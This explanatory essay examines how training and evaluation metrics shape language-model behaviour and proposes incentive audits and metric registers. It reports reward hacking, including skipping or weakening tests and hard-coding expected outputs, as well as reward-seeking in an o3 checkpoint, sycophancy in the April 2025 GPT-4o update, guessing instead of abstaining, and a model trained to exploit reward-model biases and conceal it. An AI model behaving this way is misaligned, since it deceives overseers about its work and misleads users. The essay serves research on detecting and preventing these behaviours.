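# Auditing the incentives that evaluation metrics create in machine learning training

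## What training metrics reward, and what an audit would check

Developers of large language models score what their models write at nearly every stage of development. A program checks whether generated code passes its tests, a second model rates how helpful an answer is, and users of the finished product click thumbs up or thumbs down. Each of these scores is a metric, whether the developer uses it to train the model, to choose between versions or to decide on a release. Each also rewards some behaviours more than others, including some that nobody meant to encourage. An incentive audit examines which behaviours a set of metrics makes more or less likely, and by how much.

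There is no standard procedure for auditing the incentives that evaluation metrics create in machine learning training. OpenAI has described carrying out parts of such an audit, mostly in accounts of problems that had already occurred. Other parts come from separate lines of research.

### How post-training works

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, teaches it to predict text, which leaves it good at continuing a document but poor at answering a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies the name George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and federal funds for religious organisations. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training,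 called post-training, gives the name and the dates in office and then stops.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer collects example responses, written by people or existing models, and trains the model to imitate them word by word.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores instead of being shown right answers. The model produces a rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task, and a grader scores it. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A score used this way is called a reward signal.

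Where quality is a matter of judgement, the grader is often a reward model. People (or, increasingly, AI systems) look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer trains a model to predict their choices. In Lambert's *Lecture 1* the fitting rule for the scores $r$ is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88%. Only differences count. Adding ten points to every response would change nothing.

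For mathematics and code, a program can often grade a model's output by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. Lambert calls training on these grades reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Flattery doesn't raise the grade, but the grade reflects only what someone wrote the program to check.

Large developers use many such signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says its signals for ChatGPT are meant to measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published account of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. OpenAI wrote that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

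How far a given score moves the model depends on how hard training pushes. The usual objective rewards high scores and charges a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If we treat the model as a policy, a rule $\pi$ that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability, and write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r\,] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

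where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. (Lambert, like much of the literature, writes β for the weight of the penalty, which is the reciprocal of the β here.) The policy that solves this problem multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$. For two responses A and B, then,

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{\beta (r_A - r_B)}$$

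If a habit appears in 10% of responses before training and adds one point to a response's score, the formula gives a frequency of 45% after training at β = 2 and 86% at β = 4. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, so these figures are not forecasts, but they illustrate how a modest, consistent difference in score can make an occasional habit the norm.

### Incentives and motives

An incentive is a difference in expected score between behaviours the model could adopt. If responses that open with a compliment score 0.3 points higher on average than responses to the same prompts without one, the metric creates an incentive to open with a compliment, whether or not anyone wanted it. An auditor could establish this from a table of responses and scores, without training a model.

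A model can meet that definition without wanting a high score. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues this at length for the family of algorithms that developers commonly use on language models. It argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. For example, a robot that gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin becomes better at spotting rubbish and picking it up, without needing to represent the button that delivers the reward. Turner also predicted that trained systems would not come to value reward as their main goal, which is an empirical and more contestable claim.

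In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out to measure reward-seeking, a model's tendency to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader favoured a certain coding style while the user or the developer favoured the opposite, and the other set reversed these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference the model follows. In saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a run without safety training, the grader's preference influenced behaviour more as reinforcement learning went on. When asked for a random odd number, one late version answered 4 after finding a stray block of text indicating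 that a grader would reward even numbers.

This was a single training run, and the definition is meant to cover both models that value the grader's approval for itself and models that value it as a means to something else. Still, the run shows that a model can learn more than blind habits.

Reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, is different from reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult software tests as "skip". It may do so from narrow habit, without reasoning about a grader, while a thoroughly reward-seeking model may behave impeccably as long as it believes that good behaviour is rewarded. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains that reward-seeking is difficult to identify because a model that pursues the grader's judgement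 and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

An auditor can establish what the scoring favours without first settling what goes on inside the model. But the auditor cannot say how the model will act once the scoring stops, because behaviour that is a habit may carry over differently from behaviour the model calculates will score well.

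### Four routes from a score to a behaviour

The most direct route is the one above, where the metric enters the reward and every training step pushes the model towards higher scores.

A metric can also filter the training data. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, the developer has the model write several responses to each prompt, scores them, and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best. Meta's Llama 2 and DeepSeek R1 both went through such a stage. The fine-tuning step contains no score, so an auditor who examined only the reinforcement learning would miss the metric's influence. That influence can also carry over from one stage to another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), an account of how a fondness for goblin metaphors spread through several models, describes highly rewarded outputs reappearing later as fine-tuning examples.

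Metrics also influence which checkpoint developers release, since a training run saves many versions of the model and a project usually includes several runs. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives two contrasting examples. The team behind the open model Olmo 3 released a version with stronger mathematics, code and reasoning scores over versions that did best on chat benchmarks judged by a language model. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous answers. The variant that earned that place wrote long, enthusiastic, emoji-filled answers, but Meta released a different model, which later ranked far lower. Choosing among a handful of candidates shapes behavior less precisely than thousands of training steps, because it can only select something that one of the candidates already does. But it can use metrics that would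 be awkward to train on, such as whether users come back the next day.

Finally, a metric can decide whether a model is released. A metric that people watch but never act on creates hardly any incentive, so it matters a great deal whether a bad score can block the release. According to OpenAI, its safety evaluations in early 2025 could block a launch and dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while its evaluations of hallucination and deception served more to track general progress.

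People do act on numbers informally, though, which makes the boundaries of all four routes less clear. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) points out that developers who see something undesirable during training respond by repairing a grader, adding data or restarting from an earlier checkpoint. Each response may be reasonable, but repeated often enough, they become an optimisation process of their own that fits the model to whatever the developers were looking at.

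### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's practice was to test many small adjustments independently, combine the promising ones into a single model and evaluate that model for launch. The candidates for the April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

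Adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was reasonable because, as OpenAI noted, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It is less clear how new this was. OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions such feedback as a regular part of its training, so the update may have been new in how it used the data.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported how OpenAI chose between versions of a ChatGPT model. Engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes. OpenAI used scores on intelligence and safety evaluations to narrow these to a handful, then ran an A/B test, which compared them in live use with small groups of users. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally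 as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

The offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) looked good too. But OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The company's Model Spec discouraged the behaviour, and its competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022.

According to OpenAI, expert testers felt the model was "slightly" off and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a stronger account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and opened an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on how specific the warning was, but in both, OpenAI followed its good metrics over a few people's impressions.

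The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model said it had potential. More seriously, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI acknowledged. By Sunday the company had decided that the update was a failure. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

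The version OpenAI returned to, known as GG, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. It had come out in late March with gains in mathematics, science and coding, which OpenAI did not want to lose by going back to an earlier version.

OpenAI was less certain about the cause than about the sequence of events. Its "early assessment" was that the changes had each looked beneficial individually but may have made the model sycophantic when combined. It believed that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". (Adding a signal to a weighted sum reduces the share of every existing signal.) OpenAI said that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

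OpenAI's account is plausible and consistent with the formula for optimisation pressure. But OpenAI published no weights or scores with it, and described no ablation, which would have repeated the run without the thumbs signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported a blunter internal conclusion, that the company had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Lambert's reading is similar, and he adds his own intuition that reinforcement learning will improve whichever objective is easiest to move. From this evidence, an outsider cannot determine how much of the damage came from the new signal, how much came from the other changes, and how much was already present in March.

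In response, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Nearly all of these measures act on the last of the four routes, the decision to release. The first statement also included a plan that would act slightly earlier in the process, by changing how OpenAI collects feedback so as to favour long-term satisfaction. In both documents, OpenAI stopped short of committing to work out what behaviour a new signal would reward before training on it.

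### What an incentive audit examines

An incentive audit examines the scores used in training, whereas a test examines the finished model. Testing finds the behaviours that somebody thought to test for, after training has instilled them. An audit could have been done before any training took place, by taking pairs of answers to the same question, one candid and one fawning, and checking which got more thumbs up.

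An incentive audit also differs from an alignment audit, which searches a model for hidden aims. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a practice run. Researchers taught a model about 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as favoring chocolate in recipes even where it is unsuitable. They trained the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal why, then gave it to four teams that knew nothing of this. Three teams worked out the answer, and the fourth was the only one without access to the training data. Four teams are too few to prove much, as Anthropic cautions, and real training data will rarely include a document that explains the problem. Still, it is suggestive that the successful teams got the answer by finding what was in effect a list of incentives.

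Working backwards from behaviour alone remains difficult. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and used an automated investigator to look for them. Tools that performed well when tested separately often failed to help the investigator, and success varied greatly with how the behaviour had been implanted.

The closest existing proposal is Apollo Research's training-run assessment, in which outsiders would examine checkpoints, fine-tuning data, reward signals, rollouts and the developer's record of its own interventions. Apollo mainly wants to catch scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. An incentive audit would need much of the same access, but would use it to find behavior that metrics wrongly reward, most of which does not involve scheming.

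Such an audit has to answer four questions, which the April update illustrates. The first is which signals act on the model. The list would have to include daily return visits, which helped to select HH although OpenAI never described them as part of the reward. The second is what each signal rewards. For the thumbs data, an auditor would measure how much better agreeable answers score than candid ones. The third is what the signals reward together at the weights the developer actually uses, which testing each change separately could not show. The fourth is whether training confirms the prediction, with the behaviour increasing when the signal is added and decreasing when it is removed. From what OpenAI has published, an outsider can answer the first question in part and can only guess at the other three.

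## Listing every signal and its real weight

An incentive audit starts with a register, a table of every metric that affects the model. For each metric, the register lists its purpose, the grader and what the grader sees, the prompts covered, the range of scores, the stated weight, how the metric affects the model, its owner, and the date it was added. This format combines questions from an academic documentation scheme with the logging habits of people who run reinforcement learning, and developers haven't reported using it.

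A metric can reward only what the grader receives as input. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an engineer's account of training runs on one or a few machines, warns that in the training library veRL the reward function often receives only the model's text and the reference answer. To score how the model searched, a developer must first extract the searches from that text. Without this step, a row labelled "search quality" may be scoring only the final answer.

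Here are three rows of a register for an invented assistant, turned on their side so that each metric has a column.

| | Helpfulness | User approval | Next-day return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favour answers that resolve the request | Catch answers that users dislike | Find versions people keep using |
| Grader and what it sees | Reward model trained on paid raters' choices; prompt and answer | Model that predicts thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks; whole conversation | Usage logs; no text |
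| Prompts covered | All training prompts | All training prompts | Live traffic in A/B tests |
| Range | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0% to 100% |
| Stated weight | 0.9 | 0.1 | None; settles close calls |
| Route | Reward | Reward | Choice of version |
| Owner | Post-training team | Product team | Growth team |
| Added | March 2025 | June 2026 | Unknown |

Under a very common training method, helpfulness could easily count for more or less than nine times as much as user approval, even though its weight is nine times as large.

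### Why stated weights mislead

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models on scores, has the model write several responses to the same prompt. It adds up the weighted scores of each response, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the totals typically lie from their average. The result is the advantage, which sets how strongly training makes that response more or less likely:

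$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\mathrm{SD}(R)}, \qquad R_i = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,i}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is the score that signal $k$ gives response $i$, and $w_k$ is the signal's stated weight. Subtracting the average removes whatever the responses have in common, so a signal that gives every response in the group 0.8 has no influence on training at that prompt, however large its weight. A signal influences training only to the extent that its scores differ between responses, so its effective weight is $w_k \sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of its scores within a group.

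Suppose the helpfulness model finds most of the assistant's answers about equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.05, while predicted approval varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The effective weights are then

$$0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$$

An answer that beats the average by one standard deviation on helpfulness gains 0.045. One that does the same on approval gains 0.06, so training prefers the second. If the two signals are independent, their variances add, and the "10%" signal supplies

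$$\frac{0.06^2}{0.045^2 + 0.06^2} = 64\%$$

of the variance in the total.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved the general result for very large groups. Writing $s_k$ for a signal's effective weight and $s$ for the standard deviation of the total, the correlation between the signal and the advantage is

$$\frac{s_k^2 + C_k}{s_k\, s}$$

where $C_k$ adds up the signal's covariances with all the other weighted signals. For independent signals this is just $s_k/s$, which comes to 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.8 for approval.

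Real signals are rarely independent. If pleasing answers tend to be less helpful, with a correlation of −0.5 between the two scores, helpfulness's correlation with the advantage falls to 0.28. At −0.75 it reaches zero. Beyond that, training on average favours the less helpful answers, with 90% of the stated weight still on helpfulness. (The 64% figure also loses its meaning once signals are correlated, because the covariance belongs to both of them.)

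Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment shows how much this can matter. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese, using one signal for accuracy and one for readability, with equal weights. GRPO training raised the share of outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%. Outputs could score well on readability without being translated, and Ichihara and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO's bias towards whichever signal varies more. When they put the two signals on the same scale, the share was 5.6%. Leaving out GRPO's final division did not help (70.7%), as expected, since that division changes the size of every push but not the balance between signals. The readability score itself also contributed to the problem, since adding a heavy penalty for non-Chinese text to it brought the share down to 1.2% under ordinary GRPO.

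Effective weights also depend on which model is in training. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models to write code with a seven-part reward. Passing every test has a weight of 0.60, resembling the reference solution 0.30, running without errors 0.25, and speed 0.20, while correct format, valid syntax and successful compilation get 0.05 each. A yes/no score with success rate $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which allows a rough estimate from the success rates that Hu and colleagues measured on test problems before training:

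| Model size | Runs without errors | Passes every test | Effective weight of running | Effective weight of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 61.4% | 1.75% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 7 billion parameters | 80.7% | 14.9% | 0.10 | 0.21 |

For the smaller model, the reward for code that merely runs is the stronger incentive, although its stated weight is less than half as large. These estimates pool all the problems, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same problem, where the spread is usually smaller. An auditor with the training logs could do the calculation properly, one problem at a time.

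### Putting signals on the same scale

The usual remedy is to normalise each signal separately. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a method from NVIDIA, subtract each signal's group average and divide by its own standard deviation, and only then apply the weights and add:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \bar{r}_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Every signal now has a spread of one, so effective weights equal stated weights. *Two is better than one* (2026) uses the same approach after finding that one of its two rewards had roughly ten times the other's influence on the training updates, purely because of its scale.

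Variance scales with the square of the weight, so for the invented assistant the change would cut approval's share from 64% to about 1% (0.01 out of 0.82) without anyone editing a weight. A register that lists weights therefore also needs to state the normalisation method.

CorrGRPO has a similar name and purpose but doesn't have this effect. It changes only the number that GRPO divides the total by, so a signal with a large spread still determines which response ranks highest.

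One drawback of separate normalisation is that it magnifies rare differences. If 15 of 16 responses follow the required format, the one that doesn't is almost four standard deviations below the average. In a group that splits evenly, each response is only one standard deviation from the average. When all 16 comply, the signal contributes nothing, and a small constant in the divisor keeps the calculation stable, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains. The constant barely changes the normalised score of a lone failure.

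Verma tried a similar method on a search agent trained with five signals, which were answer accuracy, grounding in retrieved text, cost, redundancy and an action penalty. None of his four variants beat his earlier version, which added the signals up but discounted the other four when the answer was wrong. Verma blames the correlations between the signals, and argues that equalising the signals also removes the dominance that correctness should have. One variant crashed and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against separate normalisation, particularly as Liu and colleagues got better results from it on several tasks. But his point about dominance holds whenever the weights are equal, so a developer who wants correctness to matter most must give it a larger weight.

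Verma's advice to check what each signal contributes, and not just its coefficient, applies under either method. To make this check possible, he logs every signal's score for each rollout, along with the version of the reward code. An auditor can calculate effective weights from such a log without new training and enter them in the register beside the stated weights, with the date of the measurement.

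### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that covers part of the register. It has six sections: system details, the intent of the optimisation, the system's effects on institutions and stakeholders, implementation, evaluation, and maintenance. Designers would list the metrics in the reward, any they use to tune the system but leave out of the reward, and any that exist only for oversight, with a reason for keeping them out. They would also report known cases of reward hacking and, if they combined several terms into one, explain how they chose the scaling.

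That covers most of a register's columns, including the selection metrics that are easiest to forget. But it doesn't include measurement, so a designer can explain why approval got a weight of 0.1 without finding out that it accounts for most of the variance.

Gilbert and colleagues meant these reports to be updated over time. Developers retrain deployed systems on data from their use, and people change their behaviour in response to the system, so a description from launch day soon becomes inaccurate. Each report therefore sets a schedule for revisiting it, lists events that should trigger an earlier update, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold, and keeps a changelog. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the key difference from earlier kinds of documentation, such as model cards, which describe a model at a single point in time.

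The proposal itself shows modest uptake. It includes four worked examples, for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic-control project Flow, and a public repository where others can contribute. BlenderBot's designers corresponded with Gilbert and colleagues about the BlenderBot example, which is some sign that a developer can answer the questions. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) later recommended the format for AI systems more broadly, including ones that don't use reinforcement learning.

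### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some documentation of this kind. Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists what it must contain, including what the model is designed to optimise for.

Few people will read the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must give it to the EU's AI Office on request, and national authorities can ask the AI Office to obtain it for them. Companies that build products on the model receive a separate document about its intended tasks, technical requirements and training data, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The Commission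 has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The documentation can also be very brief. Providers may show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which includes a form. The form's entry on training, as reposted by the compliance-software company Dastra, covers the main stages, the key design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for", in a recommended 400 words. The sample answer mentions next-word prediction, followed by training on human preferences to make the model more useful and better aligned with human values. Nearly all models are trained on human preferences, so a provider that copied this level of detail would tell the AI Office little about its own model, and could leave out every grader, every weight and every metric used to choose between versions.

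### How a register goes wrong

It is easy to copy the list of signals from the training configuration and leave out the metrics that decide what gets released. In OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update, the new reward signal was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which also counted in the A/B tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A register that listed both uses would have made it plain that the A/B test was a poor check on the new signal, since an answer that earns a thumbs-up by flattery does well on both.

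A complete register can still go out of date, because a signal's spread changes as the model learns, even when nobody changes the assigned weights. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and one for staying under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Within about 100 steps nearly every response was short enough, and correctness had dipped in the meantime. After that the length reward hardly varied, so its effective weight was close to zero. An auditor who measured it at step 300 might dismiss it as irrelevant, even though it had already changed how the model wrote and would affect training again as soon as some responses ran over the limit.

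This may be why lowering the length weight had so little effect. When Liu and colleagues cut it from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 in a larger model trained with GRPO, the share of overlong answers on a hard competition benchmark changed by less than half a percentage point. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to length being a much easier target than correctness.

Even when the scales are fixed in advance, signals need to be measured again during a run and whenever the model, the prompts or a grader changes. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each signal's average and spread once, from older translation data, and training went well, but they caution that these statistics differ between kinds of text, which can make learning unstable. Repeating the measurements takes some organisation when signals belong to many teams. Even careful record-keepers can leave out reward weights.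 The template that Verma attaches to every saved model has fields for software versions, random seeds and the evaluation script, but none for the weights.

The hardest signals to list are the ones a model inherits by imitating text that earlier models wrote, as happened with OpenAI's goblin metaphors. Verma similarly warns that in distillation, where a developer trains one model to match another's word choices, the student can pick up the teacher's bad habits along with its skills.

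A register needs a row for each set of model-written training data that records which model wrote it, which scores that model was trained on, and which scores filtered the results. It also needs an end date for every signal, because a developer can delete a reward from the configuration and keep training for years on text that the reward helped to shape. An inherited signal has no stated weight and no spread to multiply it by, so auditors can only learn how strongly it acts by measuring the model's behaviour.

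## Working out what a metric rewards before training

A register records how strongly each signal acts on the model, but not which behaviours the signal favours. An auditor can work out much of that by hand before anyone trains on the signal. The auditor writes down the behaviour the metric is meant to reward, lists the easiest other behaviours that would score as well, and gives each an expected score. The auditor then asks which of these behaviours the model can already produce. This procedure combines score arithmetic from research on hallucination with the theory of how reinforcement learning changes a policy. Developers haven't reported following it.

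Listing the alternatives takes some imagination, and a good place to start is the register's entry on what information the grader receives. A program that grades bug fixes by running tests receives only the test results. Fixing the bug earns full marks, but so does writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. If the model can edit the test files, it can also earn full marks by weakening the tests.

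The last step matters because training multiplies the probability that a response already has. At β = 2, a habit worth one point could go from 10% of responses to 45%. A habit that starts in one response in a million would need β = 13.6 to become as common. A model that writes 16 responses per prompt would show the rare habit only about once every 62,500 prompts, so training would seldom have a chance to reinforce it. The rare habit therefore belongs low on the list, but it should stay there because long runs cover many prompts and fine-tuning on another model's text can introduce a habit without reinforcement.

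### Guessing under accuracy scoring

Suppose a factual quiz awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The model is meant to answer when it knows and admit when it doesn't, but it can also guess. If it is 10% confident in its best guess, it can expect 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining. Even at 1% confidence, guessing earns an expected 0.01 points more than abstaining.

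*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that if every response scores either 0 or 1, and abstentions always score 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing. Careless grading strengthens the incentive. If the grader accepts one wrong answer in twenty, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.145 instead of 0.1.

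Some exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have discouraged guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, answering with confidence $p$ earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

which is positive only when $p > c/(1+c)$. To make guessing pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, the penalty has to be

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

That comes to 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues' text gives 2 for the 75% case, but their formula gives 3.)

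An invented example shows how this affects whole strategies. A model is given 100 questions. It is 90% sure of its answer on 50 of them, 60% sure on 20 and 10% sure on 30, and these confidence levels are accurate.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| Answer when at least 60% sure | 57 | 13 | 57 | 44 | 18 |
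| Answer only when 90% sure | 45 | 5 | 45 | 40 | 30 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each penalty makes a different strategy best. Under plain accuracy, the extra guesses gain only 3 points and add 27 wrong answers.

Even a lead of 3 points in 100 can matter, because the model already guesses before post-training starts, and training only has to leave that behavior in place. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text will invent facts it has no way to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, which had been through post-training, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

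Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a passable answer with invented facts. They doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help much, because a model that never guesses when unsure will score lower on nearly every prominent test than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. They contrast this with a chatbot that begins too many answers with "Certainly". One test can fix that habit, because it doesn't affect scores on other tests. It therefore helps an auditor to count how many metrics reward a behaviour before assuming that one new metric can discourage it.

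The arithmetic is certain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it applies to real models, but they did not test this by training models under different scoring rules and comparing them. Public benchmarks mostly affect a model when its developer uses them to choose between versions, and outsiders can't see how much the developer's own reward signals share the benchmarks' scoring. The developer can check this in its register, where any metric listed with a range of 0 to 1 and no separate score for abstaining creates the same incentive.

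A penalty needs the same examination as the metric it amends. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the invented model scores −60 by answering everything and would score 0 by never answering. "I don't know" is easy to produce, so training might settle on always saying it before reaching more selective strategies. The penalty also widens the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 point to 4. On prompts where the model always answers, that quadruples the signal's effective weight when it is added to other signals. Awarding 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer sets the same threshold for answering and keeps the gap at 1 point.

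What a metric rewards also depends on whether the model knows the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in each prompt. A single model can then be best under every scoring rule by answering when its confidence is above the stated threshold and abstaining otherwise. If the threshold is unstated, a model that abstains often does better under some rules, and a model that rarely abstains does better under others.

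### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so its net score matches the "Costs 1" column above. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. For the four invented strategies, from top to bottom, the rate would be 100%, 30%, 9% and 0%. Taken alone, this rate therefore rewards a model for never answering.

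The firm's overall Intelligence Index also uses accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% of the index and the absence of hallucination 5%. Of those 15 points, the four invented strategies would earn 6.0, 9.2, 9.0 and 5.0. A developer that chose between versions by this index would favour moderately selective answering, though the two middle strategies score almost the same.

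Rates vary widely among real models. At the start of November 2026, the lowest rates Artificial Analysis listed were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92% with only slightly lower accuracy, which suggests that admitting ignorance is a separate skill from knowing a lot.

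Google's rate has fallen even further. Gemini 3 Pro was at 88% in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was at 50% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the older and newer figures aren't strictly comparable, but that change can't plausibly explain a fall from 88% to 4%.

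These figures don't show which training metric made the difference. Google may have changed a reward, added examples of "I don't know" to the fine-tuning data, or picked a more cautious checkpoint. The rate also includes some wrong answers that aren't guesses, since a model may repeat a common misconception, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. But the figures do show that a model can answer many questions correctly without guessing at most of the ones it can't answer.

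### Tracing the path from a response to a score

The score on a factual quiz depends on the answer and the answer key. A thumbs-up depends on a person, and the response can change that person. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to reason about such cases by drawing a causal influence diagram. This is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. A decision node stands for what the policy chooses, a utility node stands for the score, and chance nodes stand for everything else that matters. (Everitt and colleagues call these last ones structure nodes.)

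They proved that a policy can gain by controlling a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path in the graph from the decision to the utility. They call this potential gain an instrumental control incentive. Formally, it exists if the expected score would change when the decision influenced only that variable.

For thumbs-up feedback, the graph has at least two paths:

$$\text{response} \to \text{problem solved} \to \text{thumbs-up}$$

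$$\text{response} \to \text{user's mood} \to \text{thumbs-up}$$

The first is the reason for collecting the feedback. Because of the second, a policy can also increase its reward by cheering the user up, for instance with a compliment.

The metric creates no incentive to influence variables that are not on a path from the response to the click. The user's mood before the conversation affects the click, but the response can't change it. Bad advice in the response affects what the user does next week, but that comes too late to affect the click, so the metric creates no incentive to cause or avoid the resulting harm.

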